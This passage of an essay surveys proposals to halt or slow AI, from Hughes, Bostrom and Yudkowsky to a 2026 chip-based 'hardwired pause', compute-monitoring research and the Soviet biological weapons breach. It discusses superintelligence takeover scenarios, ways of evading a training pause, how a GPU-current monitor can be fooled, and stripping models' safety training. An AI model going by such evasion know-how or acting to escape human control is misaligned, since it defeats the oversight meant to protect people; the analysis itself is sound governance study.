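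They still wanted society to prepare, and called for "radically new institutions" comparable to the laws and associations that Americans created in the early 20th century. They did not design one for AI. They thought Joy's warning was useful because an alarmed public might act in time to prove him wrong.

### Hughes on regulation in place of relinquishment

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, described institutions of this kind in more detail. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he accepted that the dangers Joy described were real and that even a slight chance of catastrophe deserved a serious response. But he thought bans "cannot and will not be implemented", because countries want the benefits of new technology and need research to defend themselves against its misuse.

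Hughes proposed international agencies that would inspect laboratories, watch for dangerous technology and enforce safety rules with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He also suggested taxing companies that profit from risky technologies to pay for research on safer designs and defenses, because private investors see little profit in preventing a hypothetical catastrophe.

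Companies have less reason to resist regulation than a ban, because regulation leaves them most of their profits. But Hughes's agencies would need the same access to laboratories as inspectors verifying a joint halt. He noted that neither the United States nor Russia had accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear facilities, and he expected inspections of the new technologies to be even more invasive. His plan fails along with Joy's if governments refuse to admit inspectors, and if they do admit them, a ban on at least the most dangerous work also becomes more feasible. Hughes conceded that his call for powerful international agencies might sound as "quixotic" as relinquishment, but he saw no other choice.

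He argued that AI would be especially hard to inspect because the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so monitoring would have to extend across the world's computer networks. He suggested that the groups that fight computer viruses could also look for programs that had developed a will of their own. Inspection is easier now that there are large data centers to visit. But the virus groups would find such programs only after someone had built them, and Joy had wanted to stop the research before that.

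## How Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AAAI panel looked for alternatives to a halt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the dangers Joy described seriously but doubted, like Joy's critics, that anyone could stop the research. He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with similar fears, wanted to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one.

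### Why Bostrom doubted that a ban could work

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of his examples, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody could learn from such a mistake, so he wanted people to act in advance and accept the economic cost. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

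Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop people from developing a workable technology that promised large profits. His doubt applied to a world with many independent powers and fairly limited surveillance, and to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. In such a world, some countries can refuse to join a ban, others can join and cheat, and inspectors have little to look for. He thought it would be exceedingly difficult to make a ban "100% watertight" there.

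Bostrom noted that an imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm. With machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation could be fatal. His argument is therefore strongest for technologies that could cause a disaster the first time anyone used them.

He also saw why states might fail to agree on a treaty that would benefit all of them. Suppose the treaty is worth 100 in total and any country can wreck it by staying out. If two countries each demand a payment of 60 to join, their demands add up to more than the treaty is worth, and it fails.

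Bostrom's conditions can change, and he wanted to change one of them. He recommended developing surveillance technology, partly because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. The condition about materials and factories no longer holds for the most capable AI, which needs advanced chips and huge data centers. Bostrom also said that progress had stopped or gone backward in many places, and that it might not be as inevitable as it seemed.

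Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, later compared attempts to ban technologies and found a similar pattern. Bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places and have strong incentives to do so. AI now has features of both cases, because its equipment is easy to see but many people want it. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, but he thought research and sales were easier to stop than use, because researchers usually work openly and depend on funding, and companies avoid legal risk.

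For one technology, the assembler, Bostrom was willing to go much further than Joy. He imagined that a laboratory had just built one, at a time when dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defenses against them. He wanted an international coalition to restrict what people could do with assemblers until defenses were ready, and to use force against any country that refused to join after every attempt at persuasion. So he did not consider joint restraint impossible when the danger was clear enough, though he was asking for temporary limits on use, not an end to research.

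Under Bostrom's definition, stopping technological progress forever would itself be an existential disaster, because people would never reach their potential. He listed a world government that froze progress as one way this could happen. Relinquishment with no planned end could therefore count as one of the disasters it was supposed to prevent, though a temporary pause would not.

### Changing the order of inventions

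Bostrom's alternative was "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Unlike Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, which forbids particular designs, it concerns timing. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

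Suppose that dangerous replicators will arrive in 20 years and an effective defense in 30, and that each year in between carries a 3% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over those ten years is about 26%. Delaying the replicators by four years and getting the defense four years sooner would shorten the gap to two years and reduce the chance to about 6%. Halting all research in the field for a decade would delay both inventions equally, so the gap would still be ten years.

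The half of the proposal about speeding up development largely avoids the economic argument, because companies can sell vaccines and sensors. It also doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Sandberg points out that a single careless developer can release a dangerous technology, but that one willing funder is enough to start a protective project. He cites solar modules, which became about 20% cheaper each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, and a clean substitute can then compete with fossil fuels without a ban on them.

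The other half, delaying dangerous technologies, faces the same resistance as a ban, although a delay can be useful even if some developers ignore it. Bostrom also made an exception for advances that help attack and defense equally. He wrote that these are worthwhile when responsible countries make them, because they increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. Most governments consider their own country responsible, so this exception brings back the arms race.

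A more basic objection is that people have to know in advance which technologies will protect them. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation to design a stealth bomber.

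Sandberg thinks the dangers of a technology can sometimes be predicted, particularly when they follow from its basic function. Before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell that they would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. He also gives an example of people preparing in time. Quantum computers will be able to break nearly all the encryption in common use, so cryptographers have been developing methods that can withstand them.

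AI is harder to sort this way. Safety researchers helped develop a way to train AI models using people's judgments of their answers, partly to make the models do what people want. This also made chatbots much more useful, and therefore more profitable. Work on making AI obedient can protect people and speed up the race at the same time.

In his paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that getting it early would help them deal with other threats, such as nanotechnology.

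That argument works only if waiting doesn't make superintelligence much safer. Suppose other technologies carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year until a safe superintelligence removes that risk. Waiting ten years then adds about two percentage points of risk. If a superintelligence built today would carry a 20% risk, the delay lowers the total risk as long as ten more years of safety research would bring that 20% below about 18%. Bostrom's principle can therefore support slowing AI down, if safety research is the protective technology and more capable AI is the dangerous one.

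### Strategies for everyone, a majority or a few

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to create what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose goals would remain good for people however often it redesigned itself. Yudkowsky (2008) explained this choice in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes.

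Yudkowsky divided strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy works only if everyone cooperates, because an individual or small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a particular task.

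Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies could succeed, but usually only after decades of campaigning, and he advised people not to start a campaign unless they would devote their lives to it. He preferred local strategies because raising $100 million is far easier than changing global politics.

He put a halt in the first class because he thought that one AI might be enough to destroy humanity. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could build such an AI, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to do so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%.

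Yudkowsky's fear of a single AI came from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If each improvement a machine makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the first one produces about 1,700 in total and the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. A machine that crossed this threshold might become far more capable than every rival within weeks. He imagined one AI inventing nanotechnology six hours before another and using it to shut the other down.

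This assumption also made Yudkowsky's own plan local, meaning that a single team could carry it out. If the first such machine was Friendly, it could prevent anyone from building a hostile one, so the team had to succeed only once. But the team had to get it right on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He admitted that this was extremely difficult.

The division is useful, but "everyone" includes only those able to build the machine. If building it takes a data center costing billions of dollars, a halt requires the cooperation of a few companies and the governments that can inspect them and cut off their electricity. The halt then starts to resemble a majoritarian strategy, although it still fails if one hidden project succeeds.

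Yudkowsky also distinguished a halt from a slowdown, so his argument against a halt did not rule out working to slow AI. He wrote that slowing a dangerous technology was "a difficult majoritarian strategy", while halting it tended to require a unanimous strategy, which was impossible. He recommended that people consider how far they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology.

Yudkowsky considered making people more intelligent, the route that Vinge and Warwick favored, but doubted that it would be ready in time. He compared it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which he thought would be harder than building the aircraft from scratch. He would have been glad to see people with enhanced intelligence solve the problem, but he refused to wait for them.

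### Yudkowsky's later call for a shutdown

Yudkowsky was still defending the local strategy five years later. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told visiting critics that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, and his answer was to get on with the work. One of those critics, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models and researches their safety. The idea that a careful group should reach powerful AI first can justify starting such a company, and each new company adds another competitor.

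In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He thought that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause asked for too little. Like Bostrom in his nanotechnology example, he accepted the use of force, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a data center that broke the ban.

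His reasons were that AI was becoming more capable much faster than anyone was learning to understand or control it, and that no leading laboratory had an adequate safety plan. He thought that making a superhuman machine safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that the first failure would kill everyone. He considered this the most likely result if companies continued as they were.

None of these is a reason to think a halt had become easy, but Yudkowsky's opinion of the alternative had changed. In 2008 he was comparing a halt he thought impossible with a research project he thought extremely difficult. Once he expected the research to fail, even a small chance of a worldwide agreement was the better hope. If a safe machine has a 1% chance of arriving in time and a ban has a 5% chance of holding long enough, it makes sense to work for the ban even though it will probably fail.

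His new proposal, a ban on large training runs, had also become less strange. Such a ban only makes sense if dangerous AI needs large numbers of chips, and by 2023 the leading models needed them. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument had allowed for a single defector who might need far fewer.

His institute changed direction too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report by MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances until people can continue safely, but let them keep using existing AI that is safe. Under Yudkowsky's earlier classification, this is the kind of strategy he had considered unworkable.

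### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote mostly for readers outside the AI profession. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research asked leading researchers to join a panel to discuss the same fears. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

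According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's 25 members included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Manuela Veloso, who had offered to close her laboratory if Joy shut Sun, was also a member. Joy, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not on the panel. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) writes that one group studied the near term, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third legal and ethical problems. The members then met for three days at Asilomar in California.

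The organizers deliberately chose the place where biologists had met in 1975 and agreed on safety rules for gene splicing. Selman notes in *Intelligence Explosion* that the organizers modeled their meeting on that one. Unlike the AI researchers, the biologists had paused some of their experiments before they met.

AAAI asked the panel to consider whether guidelines for research would be valuable, and whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do. Only the guidelines might have restricted researchers, because the policies concerned how machines behaved once built. Such policies were closer to Yudkowsky's approach than to Joy's. John Markoff reported in The New York Times in July 2009 that the scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

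Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were generally skeptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The members suggested explaining to the public why these outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable. They also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex computer systems, to reduce unpleasant surprises.

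Those two recommendations were in tension, because if researchers still needed better ways to find out what complex systems might do, they had limited grounds for reassuring everyone about future ones. The members knew far more about AI than most of those who had warned about it, and in 2009 programs still struggled to recognize ordinary objects in photographs. But the members' expertise was mainly in what existing methods could do. It was weaker evidence about methods that nobody had yet made to work, or machines decades away.

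Selman recalls that the panel's members saw a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed to them alarmist and perhaps exaggerated. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz traces the One Hundred Year Study, a long-running project on AI's effects on society, back to the panel.

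### Whether anyone studied how to slow AI

The panel and Yudkowsky neglected a halt for different reasons. Most of the AI researchers saw no danger that would justify one, and many of the people who did see a danger thought a halt was impossible. Few people therefore had any reason to study how a halt might work.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, complained in her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people worried about extinction seemed to her to have mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI. She mocked them for being confident enough to try building a godlike machine that would save the world, yet considering it unrealistic to ask other people not to build a dangerous one.

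Her criticism fits what MIRI was doing. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes plans for research, education and conferences. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later overview of strategy, lists a Friendly AI team, differential technological development and ways of confining an AI among the options then being discussed. No comparable research program supported the brief passages on slowing AI in Yudkowsky's chapter.

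Grace also challenged the assumption that nobody gives up a valuable technology. She pointed out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide and a vaccine would have had many buyers. The ban may have been a bad decision, but it shows that caution can stop profitable research for decades. It is weaker evidence about AI, because countries did not need the vaccine to compete militarily.

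The belief that a halt was infeasible probably discouraged work on it, at least among the people most likely to do that work. But it was not the only cause, since the subject had little money and few researchers before the 2010s, and even Friendly AI attracted hardly anyone. Joy and Hughes had also thought about inspections in some detail, so anyone who wanted to pursue the question could have done so.

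Studying how to halt AI research was worthwhile even if a halt was unlikely to succeed. Sandberg observes that the first studies in a new area often produce the most knowledge, while later ones take more work and produce less. If 50 people were studying how to make AI safe and none were studying how to slow it, moving two or three of them would have taken little away from the safety work. They might have found out which kinds of cheating inspectors could detect, or which few companies had to agree. Without such work, people had no good way to check whether a halt was as hopeless as they assumed.

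Some of Grace's readers still objected that slowing AI would mostly hold back careful developers, since careless ones would ignore the slowdown. They also feared that chips and algorithms would keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the slowdown ended. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a developer returning after four years could buy four times as much for the same money. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2008 with his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He considered faster computers harmful because they made it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a Friendly one.

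## Slowing AI by limiting computer hardware

If faster computers make dangerous AI easier to build, as Yudkowsky thought, governments could try to stop computers from getting faster. The Australian computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed this in "Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren", an essay he began circulating in about 2008. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers made a narrower proposal, to pause the training of new frontier models (the most capable models of their time) for about ten years by changing which chips factories make.

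### Berglas's plan to starve AI of computing power

Berglas feared the loop of self-improvement that Good had described. He wanted governments to limit the production of more powerful computers, to deprive any AI of processing power. He thought this was urgent because existing computers were already almost powerful enough. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines about as capable as people at most intellectual work. According to them, Berglas also wanted new processors to be less powerful than existing ones, and wanted people to destroy the existing ones.

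Limiting hardware avoids the main difficulty with Joy's proposal, that nobody knew which research led to dangerous machines. A limit on computing power holds back expert systems, neural networks and methods that nobody has invented yet. Compliance is also easier to check, because counting the chips a factory makes is easier than working out what a suspicious program might become. Joy believed that knowledge alone would be enough to build the machines he feared, but Berglas's plan makes sense only if knowledge is of little use without a powerful computer.

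Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2012 that Moore's law depended on a small number of expensive chip factories, which regulators could easily find and nobody could build in secret.

### Why the idea looked hopeless

The factories were easy to find, but Berglas's limit would have deprived almost every business and many households of some computing power, because AI researchers used the same processors as accountants and people playing games. Manufacturers sold about 300 million personal computers in 2008, and more than a billion were in use.

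AI experiments also needed very little hardware. In 2012 a neural network that recognized objects in photographs persuaded much of the field to adopt the method. Its builders trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, which cost about $500 each. People had cards like these in their home computers, so inspectors trying to prevent that experiment would have had to search private homes.

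Nobody knew how low to set the limit, because estimates of the brain's computing power varied widely. If the highest estimates were right, a limit was not urgent. But if clever software needed less computing power than the brain, freezing hardware at 2008 levels might already have been too late, which would explain why Berglas also wanted to destroy existing processors.

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable. They knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had permanently given up. By then Berglas had told them that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware, or prevent AGI in any other way. Their point about precedent is a good reason to doubt a permanent limit on all computers, but a weaker reason to doubt a temporary limit on one kind of chip. Nobody had proposed such a limit because AI did not yet have its own kind of chip.

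A limit in one country would also have moved the factories to another, so Berglas's plan needed a treaty. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, discussed treaties the following year in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He addressed the objection that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow AI by regulation. People who raised it sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so he examined how AI differs from nuclear technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites his paper for the point that secret developers become less likely to escape detection as government surveillance improves.

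A government would have some reason to keep an AI treaty even if it could cheat undetected, because a machine that nobody controls, unlike a bomb, also threatens the country that builds it. But compliance would be harder to inspect than under a nuclear treaty, because in 2009 AI still had no equivalent of the rare isotopes that Drexler had mentioned.

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

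The 2026 proposal relies on a difference between training an AI model and using one. A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a computer runs an example through it, measures the error in the result, works backward to find how much each weight contributed, and changes the weights slightly. Thousands of chips repeat these steps, continually sharing their changes. Answering a user's question, which engineers call inference, only requires running the input through the network and doesn't change the weights.

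The philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, both of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. These chips restrict the operations that training needs, so even a large number of them could not train a new frontier model efficiently. Designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed a safety test. The limits on training would apply to AI models as well as people, so they would also block the form of Good's loop in which models train their successors.

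Fithian and Holliday also summarized the plan, which they call a "hardwired pause", with the economist Barry Eichengreen in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. In the strictest design, the manufacturer would build the weights of one approved model into the circuit. As inference-only chips became plentiful, countries would phase out the older chips so nobody could use them to restart the race.

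The strictest design, an inference-only chip with fixed weights, closes a loophole. Part of modern training consists of letting a model attempt many tasks and then adjusting its weights to favor the attempts that succeeded. The attempts are inference, so someone cheating could run them on inference-only chips. If the attempts made up 80% of the computation in a training run that would otherwise take 100,000 training-capable chips, the cheater would need to hide only 20,000 training-capable chips. But the inference-only chips would have to accept the altered weights after each adjustment, which chips with fixed weights can't do.

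Stopping the chips also addresses a problem with banning only training, which is that cheating gets faster as computing power grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled a pause between two countries in which both stop improving their AI but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it cheats at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model, but if it starts cheating two years later, it needs less than six. Because the leader has less time to react, deterring a cheat takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

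These dates depend on illustrative assumptions, and Gan did not model a change in chip production. But in his model, the time to catch up shrinks because computing power grows. If new chips couldn't train models, then two years into the pause the weaker country would still need about 12 months to catch up, well above the roughly seven that the agreement requires. This is a good argument for Berglas's choice of target, since a halt to research that left chip factories running would become harder to maintain each year.

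### How countries would enforce it

Enforcement would start with the supply of new chips, which a few companies control. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that one firm sells about 86% of the specialized chips used for AI, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Some of these figures date from 2021. Fithian told Nautilus that a handful of governments could still cut off the supply.

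Countries would also have to find the training-capable chips already in use. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to trace, because a business that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to get a tax deduction. A government wouldn't need a deduction for a secret military project, so the plan relies on detecting such a project by its size. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. At roughly a kilowatt each, that many chips use as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes.

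| | Around 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for AI research | Ordinary processors and graphics cards | Specialized chips, mostly from one firm |
| Makers of the most advanced lithography machines | ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon | ASML |
| Hardware for a leading neural network | Two graphics cards for under a week (in 2012) | More than 100,000 chips for four to six months |
| Approximate price of that hardware | $1,000 | $3 billion, at an assumed $30,000 per chip |

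Until the old chips are gone, inspectors would need to check that those chips are only running models, not training them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to do this from outside the chip. He recorded the electric current a chip drew while idling, training models and running them, then built a monitor that recognized only the permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 attempts to hide training between periods of running models, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

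At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, though, because a real frontier training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips for months. Kimpson found a more serious weakness, which is that if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can miss hidden training afterward with no sign that it has failed.

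Fithian conceded that such tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into checks of this kind. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is technically harder but lets some training continue. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would also allow some training, in internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips openly.

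### What a ten-year pause would cost

Berglas's limit would have made everyone's computers worse, but under the hardwired pause people could keep using the AI they already have, and it might become cheaper. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want them because a better model usually comes along soon, a risk that a pause would remove. The economists' usual objection, that a halt gives up saleable products, therefore applies mainly to products that don't exist yet.

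Financial analysts gave similar reasons not to worry in September 2026, when leading AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), the analysts expected customers to keep using current models during a pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted no "material slowdown" in growth. Investors were less sure, and Nvidia's shares fell 3% that day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%.

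Neither reaction is good evidence about a ten-year pause, because a pause costs more the longer it lasts. If new models would have doubled the value of AI services every two years, services that stayed at their present level would be worth a thirty-second of what they could have been by the tenth year. Wider use of existing models would make up part of the difference. Eichengreen and his colleagues accept that their plan would slow AI's advance, and reply in Mint that this is its purpose. They also count the disruption that further training might cause as a loss.

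They also admit that the pause could turn the companies with the best existing models into privileged monopolists, unless governments regulate them. That would give those companies a reason to support a halt, which weakens the economic argument for them, though their smaller competitors would have a reason to oppose a halt.

Letting firms keep running existing models during a pause also makes an agreement easier to reach. In the two-firm example, with a 5% risk of disaster, a firm does better by pausing if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above one in seven. If pausing together also meant shutting down existing services, and was worth 1 to each firm instead of 3, that chance would have to be above one in three, with the other payoffs unchanged. This could become a practical problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states which don't trust the monitoring might have to switch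 off their AI chips as a last resort and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They would then lose the income from existing models.

### Old chips, better algorithms and rival factories

A census of existing chips would miss some. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* reported that Megaspeed, a company founded in Singapore, was suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls. To train a frontier model, however, a country would have to gather tens of thousands of smuggled chips in secret. Chinese companies also use chips in Southeast Asian data centers over the internet, and the United States had just restricted such access. Remote use would matter less than smuggling under a pause that covered everyone, because inspectors would check what the chips were doing, wherever the customer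 was.

People could still do harm with smaller numbers of old chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post that revives the call for hardware limits, argues that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safety training at negligible cost. A pause on frontier training would not prevent this, and chips that run only approved models would prevent it only after they had replaced the old ones.

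Better algorithms are a greater threat to the plan because they reduce the number of chips a cheater has to hide. Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. After ten years, training a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would take about 100 chips instead of 100,000, and they would fit in two cabinets. But the pause is meant to prevent more capable models. A model that would need 100 times as much computation as Astra today would still take about 10,000 chips after ten years, which would be far harder to hide. If the computation fell to a third each year instead, that model would need fewer than 200 chips after ten years, and the pause would become unenforceable well before then.

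Progress in algorithms would probably slow during the pause, since researchers find improvements partly through large training experiments. It would still continue, because they could run experiments on small machines and get help from existing AI models on inference-only chips. Eichengreen and his colleagues acknowledge that the possible length of a pause depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal allowed for the same problem. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, he wanted a ceiling on the computing power used in training, to be lowered over the years. Lowering the ceiling keeps dangerous models out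 of reach for longer, but inspectors eventually have to look for the small groups of chips that made Berglas's plan hopeless.

A country outside the agreement could also build its own chip industry. Fithian says China has probably come closest, because the United States and its allies have cut it off from parts of the supply chain. But he says it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components. He thinks either superpower would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain without the other's intelligence agencies noticing. Other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but he thinks imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting it to agree.

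He and Holliday therefore studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. They left out the case in which one country doesn't believe the danger is serious, which was enough to prevent a pause in the two-firm example. China could also be reluctant to pause because the industry is concentrated. If the agreement broke down, the United States and its allies would still have the best factories and could resume sooner.

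The same imbalance makes it less risky for the United States to slow down first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and too few chips to advance alone. The analysis concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

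## Biological weapons, gene splicing and human cloning as tests of the economic argument

A ten-year pause on frontier models would require companies and governments to give up something they value. According to the economic argument, they won't, because each gains by continuing and nobody can make all of them stop. Several decisions about biology test that claim. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and many countries forbid human cloning and the birth of gene-edited children.

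### The American renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its program to make biological weapons, and he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated". The government destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work.

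The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons. They had no civilian buyers, so no industry fought to keep them. Their military value was doubtful too, because germs take days to make soldiers ill and the wind can carry them the wrong way. The country also had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and Nixon privately told his speechwriter William Safire that it would respond with them if anyone used germs against the United States.

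Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his announcement. The British draft banned research on such weapons and provided for inspections, but according to Leitenberg the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. They may still study anthrax, and the convention gives no one the right to check whether that research is meant to produce vaccines or weapons.

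### The secret Soviet program

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight were factories kept ready for war. Together, they could have begun producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order.

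*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision partly to scientists who wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Colleagues recalled him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the most influential advocate. A group inside the state gained from the program whether or not the country did, whereas the economic argument usually treats a state as a single actor weighing its gains and losses.

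Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program was continuing, and some officials believed that it had moved into universities and companies, which a tour of the old laboratories could not disprove. After Nixon's announcement and until mid-1971, the United States had added to the distrust by using a double agent to tell the Soviets that it still had a secret program. Leitenberg thinks this lie did not affect the Soviet decision, though Zilinskas considers general distrust an important factor.

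The Soviet breach was hard to detect. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued about the explanation for more than a decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, he revealed a program ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

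Exposure did not end the program either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed and promised to abolish it, but Russia stalled the talks on inspecting its military laboratories, and the talks collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

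### What the breach does to Joy's example

Joy cited both the American decision and the convention as precedents but did not mention the Soviet breach, which Yeltsin had admitted eight years earlier. The breach weakens the convention as a precedent much more than it weakens the American decision.

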